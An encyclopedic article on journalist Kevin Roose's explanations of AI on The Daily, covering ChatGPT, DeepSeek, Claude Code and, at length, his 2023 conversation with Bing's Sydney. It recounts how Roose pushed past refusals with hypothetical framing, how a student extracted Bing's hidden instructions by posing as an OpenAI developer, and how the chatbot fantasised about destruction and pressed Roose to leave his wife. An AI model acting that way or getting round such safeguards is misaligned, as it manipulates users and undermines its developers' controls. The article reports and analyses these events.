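# Kevin Roose's explanations of artificial intelligence on The Daily, 2022 to 2026

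## The programme, the guest and the episodes

Kevin Roose is an American technology journalist who was a columnist at The New York Times for about a decade, until autumn 2026. During those years he gave at least six interviews on The Daily, the paper's news podcast, explaining artificial intelligence (AI) to listeners with no technical background. The first was in December 2022, sixteen days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The latest known interview, in September 2026, was about AI agents that had gone rogue.

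### How The Daily works

The Daily began on 1 February 2017 with Michael Barbaro, a political reporter at the Times, as its only host. Sabrina Tavernise joined him as a host in 2022 and later returned to reporting. Rachel Abrams and Natalie Kitroeff became co-hosts in 2025. A typical episode has one host and one guest, usually a Times journalist who has been reporting on the story. The host interviews the guest, and clips from the news are played during the conversation. Episodes end with a few other headlines.

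The Daily was meant to let listeners hear reporters think. Nieman Lab's *With its new daily podcast, The New York Times* (2017), a launch-day article on Harvard's site about the news business, quoted the hope for a format in which journalists "are grappling with it in real time" and talk about how they got the story. The guests worked in the same newsroom as the producers. Lisa Tobin, then the executive producer, told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that being among more than 1,000 journalists gave the producers an early view of which stories would dominate the next day.

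Episodes of *The Daily* now usually run longer than the "Twenty minutes a day" still given in the Times's description of the show. *The New York Times adds two new co-hosts* (2025), from the South Florida public radio station WLRN, describes the format as half an hour on one or two stories. The directory Play Podcasts puts the median episode at 28 minutes, with most between 24 and 34. AI episodes are usually near the upper end of that range, and Roose's first ran for 33 minutes.

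The Daily has a very large audience, though recent listener totals are hard to find. Edison Research's *The Top Podcasts in the U.S. Q2 2026* (2026) ranked it third in the country, behind The Joe Rogan Experience and Crime Junkie, by the number of different people who listen among weekly podcast listeners aged 13 and over. The ranking doesn't include totals, and the available ones are older. The New York Times Company counted 3.8 million individual listeners in August 2017, and the show drew about two million downloads a day in January 2020. In *The new co-hosts for The Daily*, the Times's announcement of the 2025 appointments, Dolnick, Szuchman and colleagues mentioned only "millions of listeners".

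### What the format does to an explanation of AI

Nobody in the studio has the job of disagreeing with the guest. The published notes for Roose's first two AI episodes list him as the only guest. One of those episodes was about Microsoft's new version of its search engine Bing. Its notes directed listeners to Hard Fork, the Times technology podcast that Roose hosted with the journalist Casey Newton, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had spoken about the product. Anyone who heard only The Daily got the arguments of the companies and any outside critics through Roose or the host's questions.

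So the host has to raise doubts on the listener's behalf. The show's staff treat this as a skill. Podnews' *'The Daily' offers five things to know about podcasting* (2026) reported that Rachel Quester, the supervising producer, told a radio conference in Jakarta to meet the audience where it is and not to "try to be the smartest person in the room". A machine-generated summary of The New York Times' *The New Co-Hosts of 'The Daily'* (2025), the episode that introduced Abrams and Kitroeff, describes advocating for the listener's understanding as part of a host's job.

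This arrangement works well for clearing up jargon but less well for testing claims. Dolnick and colleagues wanted a host comfortable with "every topic under the sun", and such a generalist learns much of the subject from the guest during the conversation. If a guest reports that a chatbot has passed a law exam, a lay host will ask whether lawyers should worry. A machine-learning researcher would first ask whether the exam questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Both questions are fair, but only the researcher's could show that the result means less than it seems to, and no one in particular is responsible for asking it in this format.

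At around 150 words a minute, a 33-minute episode holds about 5,000 words, including the host's questions, the clips and the advertising. In that time Roose had to explain how a system works, why it matters to someone who has never used it, and where it may lead. The evidence for these parts differs a lot in quality. A listener can check an account of how a chatbot produces text against existing technical papers. Claims about who stands to gain or lose rest on reporting and judgement, and nobody can check a forecast on the day of broadcast. In print, a columnist can put the forecast in a separate paragraph with its own hedges. On air, the same voice delivers all of it within a few minutes, and a distracted listener may not notice when explanation gives way to forecast.

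Roose saw looseness as a strength of audio. In an interview with the Longform Podcast he said that print pieces feel permanent, whereas on a podcast he could change his mind or tell the audience to "ask me again in a month". Newton added that listeners rather like being a little confused. Both were speaking as hosts of a regular show, whereas a guest on The Daily comes back when the producers ask. In February 2023 they asked within two days, so Roose could revise his first impression of Bing. His next known AI interview on the show was in February 2025, so any predictions he had made there may have gone without an update from him for nearly two years.

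### Roose's work and his departure from the Times

Roose wrote for New York magazine before he joined the Times, where he made Rabbit Hole, an eight-part audio series about a young man whom YouTube's recommendations had drawn towards extremism. He has written four books. The first, *The Unlikely Disciple*, is a memoir of a semester undercover at an evangelical university, and the second follows young Wall Street bankers through their first years at work. He was thus joining unfamiliar worlds and reporting on them well before he tried this method on chatbots. *Futureproof*, his guide to living alongside AI and automation, came out in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, so he had already written about the subject when The Daily first had him on to discuss it.

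Roose's fourth book, *The AGI Chronicles*, bears most directly on the late episodes. It is about the race to build artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies. In his newsletter, Roose gave the publication date as 6 October 2026, about a month after his September interview on The Daily. With that many sources inside the companies, Roose knows things that few others do. He has also spent a lot of time among people who expect the technology to transform the world. His background matters more on a show with a single guest than it would on a panel.

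By then Roose was leaving the paper. On 16 September 2026 NPR (2026), the American public radio network, announced that Roose, "formerly of *The New York Times*", and Newton would make a new show about AI with the network, called Machine Gods. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) described the two as former hosts of Hard Fork. The video-first programme was to start in October and reach NPR's member stations early in 2027, according to Podnews' *A new home for Kevin Roose and Casey Newton* (2026). NPR and Roose describe it as twice-weekly, but Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) called it weekly. *Media Monitor* also reported the hosts' slogan, "AI realism". Roose also became a contributing writer at The Atlantic, which ran an excerpt from his book.

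It is unclear whether he has been back on The Daily since then. His latest known interview, as of early December 2026, was on 3 September, thirteen days before NPR's announcement. The short biography on his website lists Hard Fork, Machine Gods and the books, but not The Daily.

### The episodes

The known series starts in December 2022 with The New York Times' *Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* (2022), on ChatGPT. The Bing interviews of February 2023 are the best remembered, because of what the chatbot wrote to Roose. The New York Times' *The Online Search Wars* covered the new Bing, and a second interview followed on the Friday of the same week. That Sunday the show ran an hour of Hard Fork in its feed, as The New York Times' *Sunday Special* (2023).

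| Date | Episode | Subject | Regular hosts at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | *Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* | ChatGPT | Barbaro, Tavernise |
| 15 February 2023 | *The Online Search Wars* | Microsoft's AI-powered Bing | Barbaro, Tavernise |
| 17 February 2023 | Second Bing interview | The Bing chatbot's unsettling behaviour | Barbaro, Tavernise |
| 19 February 2023 | *Sunday Special*, a rebroadcast of Hard Fork | Bing again, among other topics | Roose and Newton, for Hard Fork |
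| 3 February 2025 | Interview | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company | Barbaro, Tavernise |
| 18 February 2026 | Interview | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | Barbaro, Abrams, Kitroeff |
| 3 September 2026 | Interview | Rogue AI agents | Barbaro, Abrams, Kitroeff |

There may well be more interviews, most likely in the long gap between March 2023 and January 2025 or in the months from March to August 2026, so the dates are a poor guide to how often the producers interviewed Roose.

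Other journalists also discussed AI on the show. In *A.I.'s Original Sin* (2024), Cade Metz explained how technology companies had gathered their training data. In *Trapped in a ChatGPT Spiral*, Kashmir Hill described chatbot users who had begun to lose touch with reality. Clive Thompson drew on interviews with about 75 software developers for *The Workers Letting A.I. Do Their Jobs* (2026). An episode in May 2026 dealt with China.

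### Three terms, and a caution about quotations

The systems in the table are language models or products built around them. A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions are good. To write a reply, the program calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks a fragment, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Further training, on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own attempts, turns this predictor into a chatbot that responds to questions. The basic process of choosing fragments doesn't include checking sentences against the facts, so a chatbot can write fluent sentences that are false.

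DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company has published their weights, or parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, so they can cut off a user or change the model overnight. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. On air Roose calls such models "open source", as many people do. Strictly, that term means software released with what a programmer needs to rebuild it, and most developers of open-weight models do not release their training data.

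The two episodes of 2026 are about AI agents, which are models given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands on a computer. The model writes out an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. This may go on for hundreds of steps without a person directing each one. An agent's mistake can delete files, whereas the immediate result of a chatbot's mistake is wrong text that the user can ignore.

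The Times's own transcript or the audio is the version to check when quoting these episodes. The Times says in its episode notes that it publishes a transcript of each episode by the next workday. Many of the transcripts and summaries found elsewhere are made by speech-recognition software, which drops words and gets names wrong. The machine-made summary of the June 2025 hosts' episode, for example, calls Natalie Kitroeff "Natalie Kittrow". A missing "not" or "might" in a sentence about what AI will do is much harder to notice than a misspelled name, and it can turn a guess into a prediction.

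## Reporting his own encounters: ChatGPT and Bing's Sydney

Roose gave his first three AI interviews on The Daily within nine weeks. In that time, his main worry about chatbots shifted from their false statements to the influence they might gain over users. The change followed an evening with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, an experience he described to listeners three days later.

### From ChatGPT to the new Bing

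The episode of 16 December 2022 presented ChatGPT as a major breakthrough. The New York Times wrote in its description that anyone with an internet connection could now get the program to write essays, come up with television scripts, answer mathematics questions and write code. Earlier that month, the New York Times newsletter *ChatGPT is Social Medias Newest Star* (2022) had quoted Roose's verdict that it was the best AI chatbot ever released to the public. The newsletter also linked to Ian Bogost's argument in The Atlantic that ChatGPT was less clever than people thought.

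Although the episode's title raised the question of whether AI had become "too smart", Roose's main worry about chatbots in this period was that they got facts wrong. This was a sensible worry about a program that writes essays, because a student who doesn't already know the answer can't tell a wrong date from a right one when both come in the same assured prose. By the middle of February, he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem, as he wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023).

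Two months later, Michael Barbaro opened the episode of 15 February 2023 by doubting that AI could have produced a second "breakthrough" so soon, and Roose made the case for the new Bing. Its most obvious advance on ChatGPT was that it could search the web and have the model summarise the results, whereas ChatGPT relied on what its parameters had retained from training. Roose also thought the model itself was better. He had written the week before that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, and he told The Ringer (2023) soon afterwards that it was the most advanced conversational AI he had come across.

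Search didn't stop the errors. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, went through the mistakes that Dmitri Brereton had found in Microsoft's own launch demonstration. Bing had made up many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon, and gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65 when the true figure was $2.00. (Another of the complaints, about the cord on a vacuum cleaner, was unfair to Bing. Willison later learned that a version with a cord did exist.)

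When listeners heard Roose praise Bing that Wednesday, he was already changing his mind, having spent the previous evening talking to it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had a similar experience that week. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) reported that both men now saw less of a threat to Google's search business than before.

### The conversation of 14 February

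Roose returned on Friday 17 February for the episode *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*. "Something is not right," he told listeners, adding that he didn't think Microsoft had intended to build Sydney into a search engine. His conversation with the chatbot had lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words. The Times had published the full transcript the day before, so anyone could check his account against it.

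Roose began by asking the chatbot who he was talking to, and it replied that it was Bing. He asked for its internal code name, and it answered that this was confidential. His third message was "is it Sydney?" Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot, and users had already extracted it and posted it online. An hour later, the chatbot presented the same name as a secret. The episode's description and Roose's column both treat that moment as a revelation without mentioning that he had supplied the name himself.

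The chatbot's replies were cheerful at first. It wrote that it felt good about its rules and wouldn't change any of them. When Roose asked what new ability it would like, it chose seeing images, and when he asked for one image in particular, it picked the Northern Lights. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people repress and hide, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It first answered mostly with a summary of Jung from the web. It added that it was "just a chat mode", and then that maybe it did have a shadow self.

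Roose suggested that a shadow self might wish to see images or change its rules, and told the chatbot to "be as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot began its reply with a disclaimer, "Please remember that this is not the real me", then said that if it had a shadow self, that self would feel tired of its rules and of the Bing team, and would want to be free, powerful and alive. It would also want to see images and change its rules, the two wishes Roose had just proposed. Roose praised the chatbot for being honest and vulnerable, and asked it to stay in its shadow self and say who it most wanted to be. It replied that it most wanted to be a human.

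He then asked what destructive acts this self might enjoy. The chatbot began a list, but it vanished and a stock refusal replaced it. Roose asked again, stressing that the question was purely hypothetical and that no rule would be broken. This time the chatbot listed six acts, including wiping Bing's servers, running fake social media accounts and manipulating users into doing dangerous things. When he asked for something "darker, and even more extreme", the chatbot wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, but Microsoft's safety filter deleted that answer too.

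The chatbot then asked to change the subject. Roose asked it "as a friend" to keep going, and it called him "pushy and manipulative" and told him to leave it alone. He apologised, and they agreed to be friends. Roose moved to what he called a lighter topic, the people who had built the chatbot. It described three engineers and researchers named Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples, and gave them surnames and funny stories. When Roose said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, the chatbot said the names were aliases. He replied that this was unfair to it, and that its makers were probably scared it would become too powerful and betray them.

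The declaration of love came soon after. The chatbot had started to end its messages by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He wrote that he trusted and liked it, and asked it to tell him a secret it had never told anyone. After a long build-up, it wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." He hadn't mentioned love, and he spent much of the rest of the conversation trying to change the subject. When he said he was married, the chatbot replied that he didn't love his spouse and that the two of them had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. It never used the words "leave your wife", but it did write "you need to be with me", which means much the same. He asked about films, then programming languages, but each answer drifted back to love. Finally he asked for help buying a rake and got several paragraphs of sound advice. The chatbot asked if he wanted to discuss something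 else. He answered that he had the feeling it did, and it went back to saying it wanted his love.

### Why a language model produces this

For each reply, the software around a model like the one in Bing gives it a text to continue, which includes the company's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The model doesn't carry a mood from one message to the next, but that text makes some continuations more likely than others.

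Microsoft put its instructions at the top, where users couldn't see them. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to print them by posing as an OpenAI developer, and Willison reproduced the result. Several people had extracted almost the same document in other ways, so the model is unlikely to have invented it. The instructions named the chatbot Sydney, told it not to disclose that name, and asked for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". In the stories a model learns from, a character with a secret name usually ends up revealing it.

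Roose's questions also shaped the conversation. He asked for a hidden, resentful self, and the training text contains many stories about machines that resent their makers. The AI Incident Database, a site that collects reports of harm from AI, published an analysis comparing the conversation to improvised theatre, in which actors accept whatever premise their partner offers and build on it. The comparison fits the shadow-self passage closely but the love passage less well, since a good improviser would have followed Roose when he changed the subject to films.

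The chatbot's own output is a more likely explanation for that passage. Each reply continued the text so far, so one declaration of love made another more likely, and after ten of them nearly everything in the text favored one more. The messages also became repetitive in form. Reply after reply ended with the same three questions, and sentences began to repeat the end of the sentence before. A request for shopping advice could break the pattern because it led to a web search, which filled the latest part of the text with information about rakes. Thompson noticed the same effect in his own sessions and wrote in Stratechery (2023) that the most recent answer seemed to have a strong influence, so a search result would often turn Sydney back into plain Bing.

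Microsoft gave a similar but shorter explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Willison suggested a more specific cause: a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long conversation it may no longer have had access to its original rules. But length can't be the full explanation, because the reply telling von Hagen "I will not harm you unless you harm me first" began with the greeting that Bing's instructions reserved for the start of a conversation. Willison also wondered whether Microsoft had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had used human ratings to train ChatGPT's manner. Microsoft's posts about the chatbot didn't address this theory.

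Roose gave much of this explanation himself, in his column. He wrote that the model was guessing at suitable answers, that it might have drawn on science fiction about seductive machines, and that his own questions might have set up an unhinged reply. Kevin Scott of Microsoft told him he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality. The remarks from the Friday interview that the Times chose for its description concern what Microsoft had intended, and Roose was right about that. But the phrase "Something is not right" suggests a machine that has broken down. The model was continuing a text, as it does when it summarizes the news, and the fault lay in what Microsoft had built around it and how little the company had tested long conversations.

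A month later, on 14 March 2023, OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been running on an early version of it all along, GeekWire reported. Sydney had therefore been wrong even about which model it ran on. Its secret had included the claim that it was "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", a different OpenAI model built for writing code.

### Microsoft shortens the conversations

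Scott had told Roose on the Wednesday that Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of chats. The company did so two days later, on 17 February, the day of the second Bing interview. Its update *The new Bing & Edge* set a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Bing also stopped answering questions about itself, so users could no longer repeat Roose's conversation.

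Document Journal (2023) described a "#FreeSydney" movement among users upset that the restricted chatbot seemed a shell of its former self. Microsoft began to give way within days. In its next post on the subject, *The new Bing and Edge*, it raised the limits to six turns and 60 a day and promised a choice of tones from "Precise" to "Creative". The limits rose to ten and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023), and to 30 and 300 by June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so the company evidently thought it had dealt with the behaviour by other means.

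It is hard to say how much of this was due to Roose. The limits came one day after his column, but Microsoft had written about problems with long sessions before the column appeared. It attributed the limits to "a handful of cases".

### Whether he led the chatbot

Many critics thought Roose had got the answers he asked for. A writer in PopMatters pointed out that the chatbot had said only what its shadow self would want if it had one, and argued that a program without consciousness has no repressed desires to disclose. Document Journal made the same point about the chatbot's line about wanting to be alive, which looked more ominous in a screenshot than below the request that produced it.

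The critics are right about the dark fantasies, and the transcript is the best evidence for their case. Roose introduced the shadow self, proposed some of its wishes, asked for worse when the first list was mild, and kept going after the chatbot had asked him to stop. He wrote openly in the column that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone" to test the limits of what it was allowed to say, and he told The Ringer that he got the idea from screenshots of other users doing the same. The test worked, and Microsoft later conceded that its internal testing wouldn't typically have found such long and intricate sessions.

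Other people's conversations from the same days show that Bing could go wrong without Roose's prompts. In the best-known one, a Reddit user asked where the new Avatar film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the film wasn't out because the year was still 2022. When the user disagreed, it wrote "You have not been a good user" and asked for an apology. When another user remarked that it couldn't remember earlier sessions, it wrote a page of despair that ended by asking why it had to be Bing Search. It turned defensive and ended a conversation with a Washington Post reporter just because the reporter called it Sydney, according to the paper's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The Post couldn't verify the exchanges others had posted online, though Willison judged the ones he collected to be genuine because they were so similar.

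Thompson's two hours with Sydney are weaker support, since he too had steered the conversation. He asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite in every way, which Sydney named Venom, and then asked what Venom would do to a student who had revealed the code name Sydney. He also reported that copying other people's prompts never seemed to give him the same results. A model picks its words partly by chance, and Microsoft may have been changing the product from day to day. Roose's transcript therefore shows one thing the chatbot could do, but not how often users would have encountered that behavior.

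The objection is also about the audience. The journalist James Vincent, quoted in Roblog's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* (2023), compared chatbots to a mirror. He argued that they are trained on human writing, including our stories about intelligent machines, so people who see a new form of life in them are looking at their own reflection. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, complained that readers new to the subject would want to know what these models were and how people used them, but wouldn't find out from Roose.

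That is too harsh on the column, which says flatly that Sydney is not sentient and briefly explains how such models work. But apart from an early remark that these models are programmed to predict the next words, the explanation comes near the end, after well over a thousand words that describe Sydney as having fantasies, keeping secrets and resembling a moody teenager trapped in a search engine. It was harder for the podcast to avoid making Sydney seem human. The Times's description of the Friday episode says the chatbot told Roose "it wanted to be human", but in the transcript it wrote that being human would satisfy its shadow self, if it didn't care about its rules. Someone listening on the way to work can't easily go back and find that condition, as a reader can, and hears only that the chatbot wanted to be human.

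Roose also dismissed the opposite simplification, that language models merely rearrange text. In a tweet that PopMatters quoted, he called it the "most boring, lazy take". The next regular episode of Hard Fork addressed the question, and The New York Times introduced it by saying that Bing's AI "isn't sentient" but is "more than glorified autocomplete". That position is fair but hard to explain in a few minutes, because listeners have to give up the idea that the program has a mind without concluding that it is trivial.

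Roose's own reaction made the point better than his description of Sydney did. "I actually couldn't sleep last night", he said on Hard Fork, as quoted in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*. He had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots, knew how they worked, and had rolled his eyes when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one was sentient, but two hours of generated text still upset him. He came to fear that such systems would learn to influence people and sometimes persuade them to do harm, which could happen even if the machine felt nothing. That fear has stayed more relevant than Sydney's strangeness, and Kashmir Hill's later episode of The Daily dealt with harm of this kind.

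### A year later: too dull?

Roose returned to the subject in February 2024 in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. He called the Sydney column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. He wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that other companies had stripped the personality out of their products. He had also heard of engineers who listed not breaking up his marriage as their top priority for a release. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, he wrote, "talk like obsequious dorks", and the most common complaint he now heard about chatbots was that they were boring.

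He understood why companies had made their chatbots bland. They sold to corporate clients who wouldn't tolerate outbursts, and they feared regulators, lawsuits and bad press. He thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, but he regretted that the backlash had persuaded companies that blandness was the only safe choice. He argued that a chatbot could be lively and still have guardrails, and that AI might need someone to "unleash it a little". The mood of his 2026 interviews was quite different.

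The column probably overstates Sydney's role in making chatbots dull. ChatGPT came out eleven weeks before the Valentine's Day conversation, and Willison had already noticed that it was much tamer than Bing. He attributed this to OpenAI's use of human ratings in training, one of the techniques that Roose blamed in 2024 for making chatbots bland. Roose's retelling also changed the story slightly. He wrote of Sydney "engaging in Jungian psychoanalysis", but he had brought up Jung himself. He had tested dozens of chatbots in the year since the conversation, hoping to find one with some of Sydney's spark, and none had come close.

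## Analogy and live demonstration: DeepSeek and Claude Code

On 3 February 2025, a year after complaining that chatbots were boring, Roose returned to The Daily to explain how DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had caught up with the American leaders so cheaply. He used an analogy to explain the cost of training a model, since listeners can't train one themselves. In the episode of 18 February 2026, he had a coding agent build a website during the interview. Natalie Kitroeff hosted both episodes, the first before she became a regular host.

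### The Lamborghini and the balsa-wood car

Roose compared the roughly $5.5 million that DeepSeek said it had spent on training with the billions that US companies were planning to spend. His analogy used a Lamborghini and a car made of balsa wood. It immediately conveys the gap in cost, even to listeners who don't know what a parameter is.

The balsa analogy also makes DeepSeek's model sound small and flimsy, which it was not. DeepSeek (2024) reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The main training run took nearly two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips. The company saved money mostly by doing less arithmetic per token.

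Roose gave the method only one sentence. Its most important part is a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. Most layers of V3 instead contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, the model calculates how well each expert matches it, runs only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their results, giving more weight to the better matches. A shared part also processes every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion parameters, about 5.5% of its total, for any one token. It can store as much as a very large network while doing only as much computation per token as a much smaller one.

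A known weakness of this design is that the same few experts can keep getting the highest scores, so the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To counter this, DeepSeek's engineers made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen after every training step, and underused ones slightly more likely. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which take up less memory.

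### What the $5.5 million covered

DeepSeek calculated the figure, $5.576 million, by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of that time went to training the model to predict text. Turning it into a chatbot took only 5,000 hours, or about $10,000 at that rate.

Roose correctly told listeners that the $5.5 million figure left out research and salaries. DeepSeek explicitly excluded the cost of earlier research and trial runs, and chip rental doesn't include wages. But his car analogy suggests the opposite, because a car's price has to cover the designers' pay and the failed prototypes. Listeners who picture two cars will tend to assume that the $5.5 million covers those costs too.

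The number is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, a 2025 paper on what models cost to train, used general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. DeepSeek had been efficient, but its efficiency was consistent with those formulas.

The comparison with billions is weaker. Most of that money was for data centres, which would train many models and run them for customers over several years, while $5.5 million paid for the final training of one model. A fairer comparison is with the training of GPT-4, for which the survey *LLMs4All* (2025) gives estimates of $50 million to $100 million, about nine to eighteen times the figure for V3. That is still a big saving, but a listener who remembered "millions against billions" would have thought it closer to a thousandfold. The $5.5 million was also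 only for V3, released in December 2024, and doesn't include the further training needed for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025.

### Open release and the question of a ban

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. Roose gave arguments for and against releasing models this way, and both follow from what people can do with a downloaded copy. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study it directly. But a user can also train away its safety restrictions.

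The episode briefly discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at almost every kind of mental work. If training is cheap, more groups could try to build such a system, and thirty developers would find it harder than three to agree to go slowly. A cheap training run is not evidence that superintelligence is close, though.

Roose also suggested that Congress might ban the DeepSeek app. Three days later, two House members proposed a ban, but only on government devices, as Brown reported in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (2025). The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* went to a committee, and the unofficial tracker Congress Docket lists no action on it after 7 February 2025.

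The restrictions that followed cover only federal systems. President Trump signed the defence act for 2026 in December 2025. It bars the Defense Department from using or buying DeepSeek's systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek, and outside services that use it, from civilian agencies' systems, as reported in KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. A wider bill against AI from hostile countries, also limited to federal systems, was still waiting for a vote that month.

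So Congress did legislate, but private citizens can still use the app. The October order did not restrict personal use, as Udinmwen noted in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026). The release of DeepSeek's weights also limits what any ban could achieve. The government can block an app that sends data to China, but an American company can run the same weights on its own servers under another product name, and agencies may struggle to tell which of their suppliers do this.

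Open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Roose's 2025 episode has held up well on this point, since DeepSeek's success was not a fluke and American companies did not soon pull far ahead.

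### A website in 96 seconds

The Daily's *Can A.I. Already Do Your Job?* (2026) is a 30-minute episode on "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it in plain language. Roose demonstrated it by running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in front of the host. He gave it one request for a website, in ordinary language, and it produced 644 lines of code and a working site in 1 minute 36 seconds.

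The page contained an invented quotation. Claude Code corrected it after another plain-language request, then made a playable football game. The show linked to the website in the episode notes so listeners could see it.

The demonstration was good evidence for the modest claim that someone who can't program can now get a small working program by asking for it, and can change it by asking again. The process really was fast, and Kitroeff was there to see the result. A reporter's summary of the same session would have been less convincing, and an editor might have cut the invented quotation.

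That quotation was the most useful part. Web pages often carry quotations, so a model that continues text in a likely way will supply one whether or not anybody said it. The journalists could easily catch this one because it was on the screen in English. A mistake in the 644 lines of code underneath would have been much harder for them to find, because a form that stores passwords unprotected, for example, looks the same as one that protects them.

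For this reason, the demonstration can't show much about large professional software. At a big company, writing the code is an early step. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, describe later steps in which colleagues review each change, automated tests check that it works with existing systems, scanners look for security holes, and someone approves the release. The company also has to control who can alter a live system and keep a record of every change. A new website with no customers and no older code to break needs almost none of this. One successful session also can't show how often such sessions fail.

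Agents may still be able to do professional work, but the answer to the question in the episode's title had to come from elsewhere.

### Gary Marcus and the lunchbox app

Roose had tried this kind of reporting in early 2025, when he wrote a Times column about building his own apps with AI. One of them, LunchBox Buddy, suggested lunches from a photograph of a fridge. He cited it again in the Claude Code episode.

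Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, attacked the column in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*. He pointed out that code for turning fridge photos into recipes was already public, citing Deep-food, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that did essentially the same thing. He argued that the models had probably trained on it or on similar examples. If so, the app showed that a model could reproduce a familiar program, but not whether it could write a new one. Marcus called it "seriously negligent" that Roose seemed not to have asked about this.

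Marcus also argued that getting a program 80% right is often easy but the last 20% is very hard, as the makers of driverless cars had learned. He said Roose had never written code, so had presumably never debugged any, and underestimated how helpless a non-programmer would be when an app broke. Marcus thought the column read like marketing for AI companies. He feared that such articles would discourage children from learning to program and leave the country short of software engineers.

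The point about existing code is a good one, and it also applies to the Daily demonstration. Websites and simple games are among the most common things in a model's training text, and Marcus had already dismissed demonstrations that recreated Tetris or Breakout. A program with no public counterpart, or a change to a large existing one, would have been a harder test. But copying can't explain the whole session, because Claude Code had to correct the quotation on a page that hadn't existed a few minutes earlier.

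Marcus's forecasts have been less accurate. He couldn't imagine non-programmers getting these tools to work well enough for serious use, except in very narrow cases, and he expected errors in generated code to persist for decades. Errors do persist, but agents improved much faster than he expected.

As for hype, Marcus conceded that Roose had acknowledged the tools were buggy, and the 2026 broadcast included a mistake. Marcus's more serious complaint was that an interview on Hard Fork with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relayed Amodei's views more than it challenged them. A year later, Roose demonstrated Anthropic's product on The Daily and cited Amodei's warning about jobs. The warning may be sincere, but predicting that AI will replace office workers is also a way of telling employers that the product is capable.

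### The fall in jobs for young programmers

Roose backed up the demonstration by saying that employment of young software engineers had fallen by 20%. The figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers at firms that had stayed with ADP since January 2021. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had grown.

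Roose's number was therefore accurate, but it describes a narrow group. It also measures how many people are employed, which can fall without layoffs. Workers leave the group when they turn 26, so it shrinks unless companies keep hiring graduates. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) gives the example of a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age. If it stopped hiring for a year and dismissed nobody, its 22-to-25 group would shrink by a quarter.

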